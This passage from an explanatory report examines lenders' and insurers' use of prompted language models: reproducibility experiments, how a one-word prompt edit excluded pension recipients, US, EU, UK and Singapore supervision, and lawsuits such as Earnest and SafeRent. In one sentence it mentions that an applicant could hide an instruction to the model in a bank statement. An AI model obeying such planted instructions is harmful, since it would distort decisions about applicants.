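A system can score perfectly on the first two and still fail the third for a particular applicant. In Han's scoring-model test, described earlier, the original version gave one applicant a risk of 55.80%, just above the 55% threshold for denial. After the refit, the risk was 54.88%, so the result changed to referral. Each version repeated its result in all ten runs. An examiner with only the new version would find it consistent but could not reproduce the denial.

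The old version reproduced the decision exactly. Han also used it to test the stated reasons and found that changing any one of three factors lowered the score enough to turn the denial into a referral. A customer of a hosted language model usually can't keep the old version.

Exact trace reproducibility is a strict test, since one changed word counts as a failure. Han also tried a looser measure that ignored wording and compared the figures and recommended actions at each step. A single call to the small Llama model passed on 25% of his 32 invented financial cases, and chains of five or more agents passed on none. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because longer chains have more steps that must match.

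### Stable because every applicant gets the same answer

Outcome reproducibility can be high because a system no longer distinguishes between applicants. Han showed this with 32 real home-equity applications. The original scoring model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. Han ran each application five times through two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, in arrangements of 1 to 50 agents. In the larger arrangements, only the first agents saw the application, and the last agent based its decision on the others' reports.

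To measure how far a system distinguishes between cases, he used entropy, which is zero when every case gets the same decision. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of applicants whose most common result is approval, referral and denial, then

```
differentiation = -(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3
```

A decision that no applicant gets adds nothing to the sum. The maximum is 1, when the decisions split evenly. The scoring model's original decisions come to 0.997. These are some of the results for the language models, with the temperature left unset:

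| Model and agents | Outcome reproducibility | Most common decisions for the 32 applicants | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 1 agent | 86.3% | 32 approved | 0 |
| 3B, 2 agents | 66.3% | 3 approved, 22 referred, 7 denied | 0.739 |
| 3B, 10 agents | 61.9% | 13 referred, 19 denied | 0.615 |
| 3B, 50 agents | 74.4% | 2 referred, 30 denied | 0.213 |
| 8B, 1 agent | 88.8% | 31 approved, 1 referred | 0.127 |
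| 8B, 10 agents | 81.3% | 1 approved, 31 referred | 0.127 |
| 8B, 30 agents | 69.4% | 26 referred, 6 denied | 0.439 |
| 8B, 50 agents | 83.1% | 30 referred, 2 denied | 0.213 |

No application produced identical text in all five runs in any of these arrangements. With the 3B model, going from 10 to 50 agents raised outcome reproducibility from 61.9% to 74.4%, but the system was now denying almost everyone, so the higher figure alone does not show an improvement. The same model had perfect scores for both outcome and trace when it approved all 32 applicants at temperature zero, as described earlier.

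Han attributes the collapse in long chains to summaries, each of which can drop a detail that no later agent can recover. Two applicants with different debts may both become "moderate risk", and the last agent then can't tell them apart. This explanation is plausible, but the results on real applications support it only weakly. The 3B model was worst at separating applicants with one agent and best with two, while the 8B model showed no steady decline. Adding agents also changed how much text each run produced and how many agents worked in parallel, so the test can't isolate the effect of a longer chain.

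The warning about the measure is better supported, and it probably applies to larger models too. On the invented cases, Claude Sonnet 5's differentiation fell by 68% between a single call and the longest chain tested. A firm should therefore report the distribution of decisions alongside any repeat rate. It also needs to test the model on cases with known right answers, because a model that approved applicants by the first letter of their surname could score well on both measures.

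### One changed word

A firm can change its own system as much as a provider can, sometimes by changing a single word. For example, an employee might replace "income" with "salary" in the prompt containing the 43% rule from the first section, to match the wording of a new application form, without meaning to change the rule.

One applicant has a monthly pension of $3,000, a part-time salary of $1,000 and little in savings. Her debt payments are $1,400 a month.

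```
before: 1,400 / 4,000 = 35%   → continue
after:  1,400 / 1,000 = 140%  → refuse
```

Here is what happens when the lender runs 1,000 past applications through both prompts:

| Main source of income | Applications | Approved with "income" | Approved with "salary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 950 | 570 (60%) | 570 (60%) |
| Pension or public benefits | 50 | 30 (60%) | 6 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 576 (57.6%) |

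The overall rate drops by 2.4 percentage points. Someone reading a monthly report could easily miss this, because chance alone can move the rate by three points. The change is much clearer in the group results. If about 3% of decisions changed at random between runs, that would affect one or two of the 50 people with pensions or benefits, far fewer than 24.

The change is also a legal problem, since Regulation B does not let a lender exclude income merely because it comes from a pension or public assistance. Nobody intended to exclude these applicants, and a reviewer who compared the two prompts might well have approved the edit as a change of style.

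### Treating a prompt edit as a model change

It is safest to assume that any edit could change decisions. Ojewale and colleagues recommend tracking versions of prompts and retrieval databases so that the firm can trace each change to a person and a time. Hatzesberger and Nonneman similarly advise actuaries to pin the model, which means requesting one exact version, and to rerun a fixed set of regression tests after any model change. Regression tests check that what worked before still works.

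For the lender in the example, the procedure could be:

1. Save the new prompt as a separate version, with its author, date and purpose.
2. Run the old and new prompts on the same test cases and compare the decisions one by one.
3. Have someone other than the author review the changed cases and record the approval or rejection.
4. Release the new version, and log its number with every decision.
5. Keep the old version ready, so that staff can return to it quickly.

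The second step depends heavily on which cases the lender chooses. If 5% of applicants live mainly on pensions or benefits, a random set of 20 past applications has a 36% chance of containing none of them:

```
0.95^20 ≈ 0.36
```

The lender should include unusual incomes, missing documents, borderline files and matched pairs, and keep the right answers out of the prompt. In one of Hatzesberger and Nonneman's projects, language-model agents translated actuarial programs from one programming language to another, and the translating agent could not see the correct results. Ten translations of each program differed in wording, but all passed the same tests. A lender can likewise accept different explanations as long as the figures and decisions are right.

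Returning to the old prompt, known as a rollback, protects only future applicants. If the edited prompt had gone live, the 24 people it wrongly refused would need new decisions, and the lender could find them only if its log recorded the prompt version. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes this kind of review as tracing a complaint to its cause, then finding every other decision the same fault affected.

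The firm cannot roll back to a retired model, so it also needs a fallback. Hatzesberger and Nonneman suggest returning to a process without AI, and ask whether rule-based software would suit critical tasks better from the start.

### What the records cost

A complete log can contain payslips, bank statements and medical reports, and a breach could expose thousands of applicants at once. The GDPR also requires firms to limit the personal data they hold and, in some cases, to erase it on request. Hatzesberger and Nonneman recommend removing or disguising identities before the model reads a file, or running the model on the firm's own systems.

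If details are removed only from the stored copy, the model would read different text in a replay. If the applicant's name had influenced the decision, a copy without the name could hide that. Storing a hash, a short code calculated from a document, doesn't solve this. Khatchadourian notes that a hash can help detect a change but can't explain it without the content. A reasonable compromise is to keep an encrypted original that few people can open and a redacted copy for routine reviews.

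Vendors' secrecy is harder to manage because a lender can log everything it sends and receives but can't inspect or preserve a closed model. Hatzesberger and Nonneman observe that a few dominant providers set the terms and leave insurers with little leverage. When firms share a supplier, a change to its system could also affect many of them at once. In 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023, Han found that two conventional underwriting systems handled 78% to 90% of automated decisions each year. Those figures indicate how many decisions such a change could affect, though they don't show that lenders were unable to replay past ones.

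An open model avoids this dependence because the firm can store the model file and the software that runs it, but the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Staying with an old version also preserves its errors, so a model that misreads bank statements will misread them again in every replay. Han acknowledges that a newer model may make better decisions, even though the firm would no longer be using the model that made its earlier ones.

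A firm that can store its old model can keep it for examinations and use a better one for new applicants. A firm that can't has to choose, and it should usually give the next applicant the more accurate decision, provided it kept full records and tested its reasons before the old version disappeared. The hybrid design makes that choice easier because the firm can rerun coded rules for as long as it keeps the code, and an examiner who doubts the $9,000 figure can read the bank statement without the old model.

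## What do supervisors ask of firms that use these systems?

Supervisors mostly ask a firm to prove that it controls its systems. They want an inventory, a written program, test results and the name of someone responsible. Unlike an applicant with a complaint, a supervisor can ask for these before anything has gone wrong. Hardly any of supervisors' published questions mention the prompt, and the main US guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI.

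### The model bulletin for US insurers

The NAIC can't make law, so it writes model texts that states may adopt. In its December 2023 model bulletin on AI, it reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI. It also expects each insurer to keep a written AI program covering governance, risk controls and outside vendors, with stricter controls where a system could do consumers more harm. It encourages testing for errors and bias but sets no pass mark. About half of the states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by April 2026, according to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026).

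Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told state regulators in August that a written program shows little about how a firm behaves, according to minutes published by the NAIC. He said two companies can have the same policy and very different practices, and that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to a change. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. When he questioned insurers himself, they most consistently answered that a human is in the loop, but he had seen little documentation.

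### The questionnaire tested in 12 states

The NAIC wrote a questionnaire for examiners to check what insurers do in practice. In December 2025, regulators discussed the draft with interested parties and edited it, according to minutes from NAIC (2025). NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) named ten states that would try it: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The pilot began in March 2026 and was to run through September. By August, the questionnaire had been renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

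Some states used the NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate set of questions. Mondaq's legal commentary *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* described a pilot request as partly "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect what examiners look at later, so an insurer could not safely treat it as just a trial.

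Version 5.0, which the NAIC prepared for public comment in September, has four exhibits.

| Exhibit | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each area of the business, how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact, and a model inventory |
| B | The insurer's AI program, including board reporting, vendor oversight, independent testing, consumer complaints and explainability |
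| C | For each high-risk model: name, version, purpose, limitations, test methods, date of the last test, and any regulatory action over its use |
| D | Which of 25 types of data a model uses, such as income, medical records, criminal convictions or aerial images, and where the data come from |

An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. States may change or add questions.

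### What the questionnaire would find out about a prompt

None of the four exhibits includes a request for the prompt. The word "prompt" appears only in a definition, which explains that an AI agent does more than respond to a single prompt.

The invented home insurer from earlier might use one prompt to extract the roof's age from inspection reports and another to recommend the preferred or standard program. An underwriter would make the final choice.

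In Exhibit A, the recommending model counts as having direct consumer impact because it suggests an answer to the person making the decision, which the supplement calls "augmentation." The extracting model provides a fact, such as a roof's age, without suggesting a decision. The supplement calls this "support" and doesn't include it in the definition of direct consumer impact, even though a wrong roof age can put a customer in the wrong program. If code acted on the roof age without an underwriter, the insurer should arguably report the whole arrangement as automated, but the form doesn't rule out a different answer.

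Exhibit C comes closest to covering the prompt. In it, the insurer gives the model's name and version, its limitations and any guardrails, and explains how it tests for accuracy, unfair discrimination and drift (a loss of performance over time). The insurer could answer fully without disclosing the instruction that separates preferred from standard customers. If it later rewrote that instruction, the model's name and version would stay the same. An examiner comparing answers from before and after the change might see nothing new except a later test date, if the insurer had tested again.

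The exhibit also covers only high-risk models, and the insurer sets the criteria for risk. An examiner can question the classification by asking for the risk assessment and the inventory from Exhibit A. If the insurer regards a prompt as a mere setting and has left it out of the inventory, the examiner would have to think to ask about it.

Exhibit D fits prompted decisions badly because it was designed for fitted models. Under its instructions, an insurer leaves a row blank if that type of data played no part in developing the model. An insurer that rents a general-purpose model did not develop it, and the model receives applicants' medical records only when it reads their files. One column covers how the model uses each type of data, which suggests that such records belong in the table, but the instruction gives the insurer a reason to omit them. Adding a question about which data the insurer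 puts into prompts would fix this.

Imsirovic had told regulators that an insurer using generative AI should know what prompts it uses, because the system's output is harder to explain otherwise. He also said a firm has to control the prompt, the retrieved information and the system's permissions, as well as the model. He said that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a larger computing budget alone improved models' performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59%. Approving a model may therefore not amount to approving how a firm uses it.

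The standard form does not include a request for the prompt. An examiner can still ask for it under general examination powers, and any of the 12 states could have added the question. The omission matters mainly because examiners with little AI training are likely to rely on the form.

### What the industry objected to

Trade groups criticized the project from the start. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI, 2025) asked for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused framework" that would protect confidential information. Its more detailed letter of July 2026, included in the NAIC papers, shows which objections succeeded.

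| ACLI's request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Leave out generalized linear models, the standard formulas of insurance pricing | Refused, but insurers count them in a separate column |
| Drop the rows on legal work and on services to insurance agents | Both rows are gone |
| Limit the "other" category to uses that affect consumers or finances | Accepted |
| Define "AI model" | Accepted |
| Define the "insurance regulatory standards" on which other definitions depend | Not done |
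| Delete Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Kept, with a note that regulators can tailor it |
| Let insurers reuse an answer given to another state | Regulators "may accept" an earlier answer that is still current |

The most substantial dispute was over linear models. ACLI argued that these models are transparent and that regulators already review them. It cited EIOPA's finding that the risks came mainly from governance and business practices, and less from the form of the model. According to the supplement, linear models can still cause unfair discrimination and need checks on their data and performance. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the change in September as a broadening of the pilot.

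Both sides have a point, and the separate column is a sensible compromise. It lets an examiner see that an insurer has 40 conventional formulas and one generative model, and focus on the latter. ACLI's proposed exclusions would not have helped an insurer that makes decisions with a prompted model, because ACLI wanted to exempt fixed rules and transparent formulas and concentrate on systems whose inputs are hard to connect to their outputs.

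The working group planned a second round of comments on version 6.0 and a vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting. NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists the meeting for November 14–17 in Dallas. These plans predate the meeting, so they don't show that regulators adopted the text. If adopted, the supplement would become a standard resource for examiners, but it wouldn't create a new duty for insurers, because each state can choose whether to use its exhibits.

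California is also surveying insurers on how they use and govern AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The state will hold a public workshop on December 15, and answers are due on December 30. It will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards. It has also finalized solvency rules that require insurers to assess how AI could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

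### A register of outside vendors

An insurer can't answer every question about a model it rents, so a separate NAIC working group plans to have suppliers of data and models register with regulators. *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the proposal still included substantial registration and review requirements, but regulators were considering comments that could narrow which suppliers must register and what they must provide.

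ACLI (2026) called a compulsory framework unnecessary because the model bulletin already covers outside AI systems. But the bulletin makes the insurer responsible for its vendor, and a small insurer has little chance of getting test results from a large AI company that doesn't want to share them. Regulators could request the results once on behalf of every insurer.

For prompted decisions, the harder problem is deciding which companies to register. A company that sells a finished underwriting tool with its own prompt is an obvious candidate. A company that rents out a general-purpose model sells nothing specific to insurance, and its model becomes an underwriting system only when the insurer writes the prompt. If the register covers only companies that sell tools, regulators could learn a good deal about the tools but almost nothing about the models beneath them. If it also covers companies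 that rent out models, those companies could truthfully say that they don't know how insurers use them.

### Federal guidance for banks leaves generative AI out

For 15 years, US banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. The two agencies expected banks to develop models soundly, keep monitoring them and have them validated by people who had not built them. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from someone with the knowledge, independence and authority to get a model changed.

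In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance with a shorter text aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the basic approach but expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that they are new and changing quickly. The agencies said they would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

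The exclusion has an odd result for the three versions of the invented 43% rule.

| How the bank applies the rule | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Rule engine | No, because it is a simple fixed rule |
| Scoring model | Yes |
| Prompted language model | No, because it is generative |
| Decision model | Unclear, because it returns a probability and writes no text |

A bank therefore gets the most detailed advice on the scoring model, whose formula it can print out and whose results don't change between runs. The agencies' reason for leaving out the language model is understandable. Validators usually test a scoring model by comparing its predictions with later defaults, and they would learn little from that method about whether a prompt leads the model to count a parent's gift as savings. But independent review, testing before use and control over changes would work just as well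 for a prompt, so the agencies could have applied those parts of the guidance to language models.

The guidance still calls for banks to choose suitable controls for the tools it excludes, and general rules on safe and sound banking and on outside suppliers still apply, as does ECOA. An examiner who finds that nobody tested an approval prompt can still object, but can't cite a federal text that sets out what the test should have been.

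Banks and examiners may disagree about the last row of the table. A bank that wanted to avoid the guidance could call a decision model generative because it was built from a language model. An examiner could reply that a system that turns an application into a probability of "refuse" does much the same job as a scoring model. The examiner's argument seems stronger, because the bank would use either model's output in the same way.

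### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fill part of the gap

Many mortgage lenders are not banks, so the bank agencies' guidance never applied to them. But most sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and both companies now set conditions on AI use in their contracts with lenders.

Freddie Mac's requirements came first, taking effect on March 3, 2026. A lender that uses AI or machine learning for loans it sells to Freddie Mac needs a governance framework that identifies, measures and manages the risks. The lender must also assign responsibility, and monitor and audit its systems. The requirements mention attacks such as adversarial inputs, which matter for prompted decisions because an applicant could hide an instruction to the model in a bank statement.

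Fannie Mae's rules on lenders' use of AI took effect on August 6, 2026. Lenders must have written policies, take responsibility for their suppliers' use of AI, and tell Fannie Mae on request which AI tools they use and for what purpose.

Neither set of requirements excludes generative AI, so a nonbank mortgage lender that uses a language model to read payslips faces more specific AI requirements than a large bank that uses the same model for credit cards. A lender that breaches its contract may have to buy back loans or may lose the right to sell them, which can threaten a nonbank lender's survival more than a regulator's criticism would. A refused applicant can't enforce these requirements, because the lender owes them to the buyer of its loans.

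### State AI laws and the federal effort to stop them

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, including lending and insurance, in 2024. It would have required firms to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk program and assess each system's impact. The legislature first delayed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. (Colorado's separate rules on insurers' algorithms remain in place.)

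The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires firms to tell people about automated systems that materially influence a decision, and to let them correct wrong data and ask for human review after an adverse result. Firms must keep records for three years, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. This is a large change for prompted decisions, because the 2024 law would have made a lender look for a gap between racial groups before any applicant complained, while the new one relies much more on applicants to notice that something is wrong.

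Other state laws reach less far into lending and insurance than their titles suggest:

- Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids systems developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. It exempts insurers already subject to insurance discrimination law and treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law.
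- California's privacy regulations will require notices and a right to opt out when software replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including lending, from January 2027. But the underlying statute exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which takes in most of a consumer lender's files.

The federal government wants fewer such laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that six months after the order, states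 were passing more AI laws and Congress had stalled.

State rules for insurers are better protected from federal law than state rules for lenders. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute doesn't override a state insurance law unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A general ban on state AI laws might therefore end Colorado's rules for lenders but not its rules for insurers. Congress could end both by naming insurance in the ban.

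### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk only when they concern individuals. Its high-risk list leaves out loans to companies, fraud detection systems, and car, home and business insurance.

In May, EU legislators agreed to delay the high-risk rules for credit and insurance from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, so lenders have about a year left to prepare.

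The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Check data for errors and possible bias | Ensure that input data are relevant |
| Write technical documentation and build in logging | Keep the logs |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
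| Test accuracy and resistance to attack | Watch for problems and report them |
| Assess conformity with the Act and register the system | Assess the effect on fundamental rights, and tell applicants that it uses the system |

A lender that writes an approval prompt, connects it to application files and starts using the result under its own name has in effect developed a high-risk system, even if an AI company built the model. This is because the Act's rules concern systems with a purpose, and a general-purpose model has no lending purpose until someone gives it one. The lender would then have the duties in both columns, including those the law designed for software manufacturers, and not just the duties of a deployer.

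A firm can't easily avoid the Act's requirements by using the model only for a first look at the file. The Act exempts systems that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people, which means evaluating personal traits such as their finances. A model that only sorts documents by type might qualify, but one that reads bank statements and estimates how much an applicant can afford almost certainly would not.

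For credit and insurance, the firm does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector. Banks can meet some of the duties through the internal controls that banking law already requires. The national financial supervisor will normally enforce the rules, and fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In August 2025, EIOPA issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI uses outside the high-risk list. EIOPA tells national supervisors to expect sound data, fairness, records, explanations, human oversight and security from insurers, in proportion to the risk. Car insurance is outside the list, so an insurer that uses a prompted language model to choose car insurance customers doesn't have to complete a conformity assessment, but its supervisor may ask about many of the subjects that assessment covers.

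### Britain and Singapore

Britain has no general AI statute, and its financial regulators have not written a single set of rules for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing rules. The main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. The committee's concern is reasonable, because a manager may accept responsibility for a lending prompt without knowing how many matched pairs would count as an adequate test.

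The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has more specific expectations for the largest banks. Under its model risk principles, in force since May 2024, a model's inputs and outputs may be qualitative as well as quantitative. A prompt that returns "refuse" easily fits that definition. The principles also ask banks to consider similar controls for important fixed rules. A British bank's rule engine, scoring model and prompt could therefore all fall within one framework, while the American guidance covers only the scoring model.

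The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018 and proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The proposal covers all financial institutions and explicitly includes generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would then apply controls to match the rating, including testing before use, monitoring and control over later changes. The American agencies have left much of this open for generative AI.

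### One rewritten prompt under each regime

The regimes are easiest to compare by applying each one to the earlier edit, which replaced "income" with "salary" and unintentionally excluded most applicants living on pensions or benefits. The EU row assumes the high-risk rules already apply, and the Singapore row follows the 2025 proposal.

| Lender | Who must be told about the edit | What must be tested | What a supervisor or loan buyer can inspect |
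|---|---|---|---|
| Large US bank | Nobody in advance | No test specific to generative AI | Almost any record, through a bank examination |
| US nonbank mortgage lender | Nobody in advance; Fannie Mae can ask about the tool | What the lender's own AI framework requires | Its AI policies and use, under its contracts |
| Lender covered by Colorado's 2027 law | Nobody in advance; refused applicants learn that the system played a part | No general test for discrimination | Three years of records, for the attorney general |
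| EU consumer lender | Nobody for a minor edit; a major one requires a new assessment | Accuracy and possible bias, under the lender's quality controls | Technical documents, test results and logs |
| Large British bank | Nobody in advance, unless the regulator would expect notice | Whatever revalidation the bank's model policy requires | Almost any record, with a named manager answerable |
| Singapore bank | Nobody in advance | The effect of the change, in proportion to its risk | The inventory, risk rating and change records |

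No regime requires routine approval of a prompt before a lender uses it. In much of US home and auto insurance, however, a one-word edit to a prompt could change a filed rate and require a new filing.

The EU row depends on whether the edit is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A lender could plan for routine wording changes by describing in its technical documents how it will test them. The "salary" edit would probably have passed as a routine change. If the lender later found that the edit had caused unlawful discrimination, it might have to report a serious incident to its supervisor.

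A rule that applies only to important changes will probably miss an edit that nobody thinks is important. The British and Singaporean approaches come closest to requiring a test of every edit because they treat change control as part of managing the system, but they still let the firm decide which changes need a full test. A supervisor could close much of the gap by asking the firm for every version of the prompt used in the past year, along with the decisions that changed when each version replaced the previous one. None of the published American forms includes this request.

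## What have enforcers and courts done so far?

As of December 2026, no enforcer or court is known to have acted against a lender or insurer for using a prompted language model to refuse someone or set their price. A case may have gone unnoticed, because dozens of state insurance departments and European authorities publish their own decisions. The closest American precedents concern older kinds of software, and the EU Court of Justice's rulings on explanations concerned credit scores.

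| Case | What the software did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Earnest | Scored student loan applicants | Settled in July 2025; Earnest denies the allegations |
| SafeRent | Scored people applying to rent a home | Settled in November 2024 without an admission |
| Huskey v. State Farm | Allegedly picked out home insurance claims for extra checks | Exchange of evidence continuing in February 2026 |
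| Lokken v. UnitedHealth | Allegedly decided when to stop paying for nursing care | Contract claims continuing in September 2026 |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | Picked out medical claims for refusal | Two claims continuing in August 2026 |

None of the five has gone to trial. The court rulings so far have decided only whether a claim may go ahead and what evidence the parties must hand over.

### The Earnest settlement

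Earnest Operations, a private student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), attributes some of the unlawful practices to "AI use", but the main model at issue was a scorecard with variables and weights that staff chose because they expected them to predict default. The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated underwriting decisions, which would include a prompted model used this way.

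This is the state's account, and Earnest denies breaking any law. Earnest put applications through two early screening stages and a final risk score. The early stages included knockout rules, which rejected anyone who failed a fixed condition. Until June 2023, one of these rules rejected every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before Earnest had assessed their ability to repay. The state alleged that this risked discrimination based on national origin.

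Until September 2017, the scorecard for refinancing student loans also used the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default. An applicant with a good income and no missed payments could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. According to the state, this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

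Earnest's underwriters could override the score until 2018, although the written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions. They worked from a five-page list of factors with no guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter might give a discount to someone at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Underwriters had no standard way to record their reasons. Earnest later designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce these earlier decisions.

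The refusal letters also sometimes gave the wrong reason. Employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times left out factors the models used, such as school rank and degree type. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest then introduced a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced none. In those cases, an employee had to work out the reason without being able to see why the scoring model had declined the application.

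The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any.

Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to

- set up an oversight team, with a named chair, to which employees can report bias without reprisal;
- test models, knockout rules and human underwriting every year, and test the models and rules again after events such as a model update;
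- keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
- keep records of every underwriting decision for four years;
- use interpretable models, and be able to check each reason in each refusal letter;
- stop using school rank, the cohort default rate and the green-card rule;
- report to the attorney general after an initial review, then yearly for three years.

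Much of this would also apply to a prompt. A lender could paste Earnest's five-page list into a prompt and have the same problem, because the model would have to decide how much weight to give each factor. Adding past decisions to the prompt as examples could reproduce any bias in them, as the second model allegedly did.

The ban on school variables would be easier to evade, even by accident. A prompted model might receive neither school rank nor the cohort default rate and still react to a college's name on a payslip or transcript. In Cook and Kazinnik's experiment, naming a historically Black university was enough to change some models' interest rates. To achieve the settlement's purpose, a lender would have to remove the name as well.

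The state's disparate impact claim would be harder to bring now. It argued that the cohort default rate violated ECOA through its effect on Black and Hispanic applicants, a theory that Regulation B has rejected since July 2026, though lawsuits are challenging the change. Massachusetts could still call the practice unfair under its own consumer protection law. The change doesn't affect the allegations about refusal letters, which don't depend on disparate impact.

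Earnest stopped using the cohort default rate nearly eight years before it settled, but the settlement requires it to keep new records for only half that long.

### SafeRent's tenant scores

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, received an email in 2021 telling her that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to Fortune (2024). She became the lead plaintiff in a class action alleging that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. The suit relied on the Fair Housing Act and on state law, which also forbids discrimination by source of income.

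A housing voucher is a public subsidy toward rent. Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says that housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. For a $2,000 apartment, the tenant would owe about $540 a month. The firm says that the score did not account for these payments and that landlords could not adjust it. If so, the score measured applicants' ability to pay rent that housing authorities would mostly cover.

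In July 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to dismiss most of the case against SafeRent. The case settled for $2.275 million, and a judge approved the settlement on November 20, 2024. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers one class of applicants defined by income source and another defined by race. SafeRent admitted no fault and maintains that its scores comply with the law.

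In the settlement, SafeRent also agreed to five years of limits on its scores and on accept-or-decline recommendations based on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher.

A mortgage lender could repeat the alleged mistake by leaving one sentence out of a prompt. If the prompt did not mention a housing subsidy, the model might count the full monthly payment against the applicant's income. The applicant could bring the same kind of claim under the Fair Housing Act, but someone applying for a car loan would have to rely on state law or on the disputed reading of ECOA.

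### State Farm's handling of home insurance claims

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that fraud-detection software sent their insurance claims for extra checks more often than white homeowners' claims. Their initial evidence was a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, according to Jacqueline Huskey's *Class Action Complaint* (2022). NPR Illinois (2022) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers put the probability that chance explained the racial differences at less than 1% for requests for more information and less than 5% for waiting times.

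These figures, if accurate, suggest a difference in treatment but do not establish its cause. The survey could not show what software State Farm used, and claims from the two groups might differ in size or type. The plaintiffs also allege that the insurer used information such as location and browsing history as a proxy for race.

State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that federal law leaves insurance to the states, that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a disparate impact, and that they had not met the requirements of the Fair Housing Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a summary of the case with its docket, describes a mixed result in September 2023:

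| Part of the Fair Housing Act | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Making a home "unavailable" | Dismissed, because slow claims had not cost the plaintiffs their homes |
| Home loans and similar transactions | Dismissed, because the section does not cover insurers |
| Terms and services connected with housing | Allowed to continue, because home insurance is closely enough tied to home sales |

The judge found the survey and the alleged link to claims software enough for a disparate impact claim to go ahead. She rejected the argument about state regulation for now, but said this could change as the case develops.

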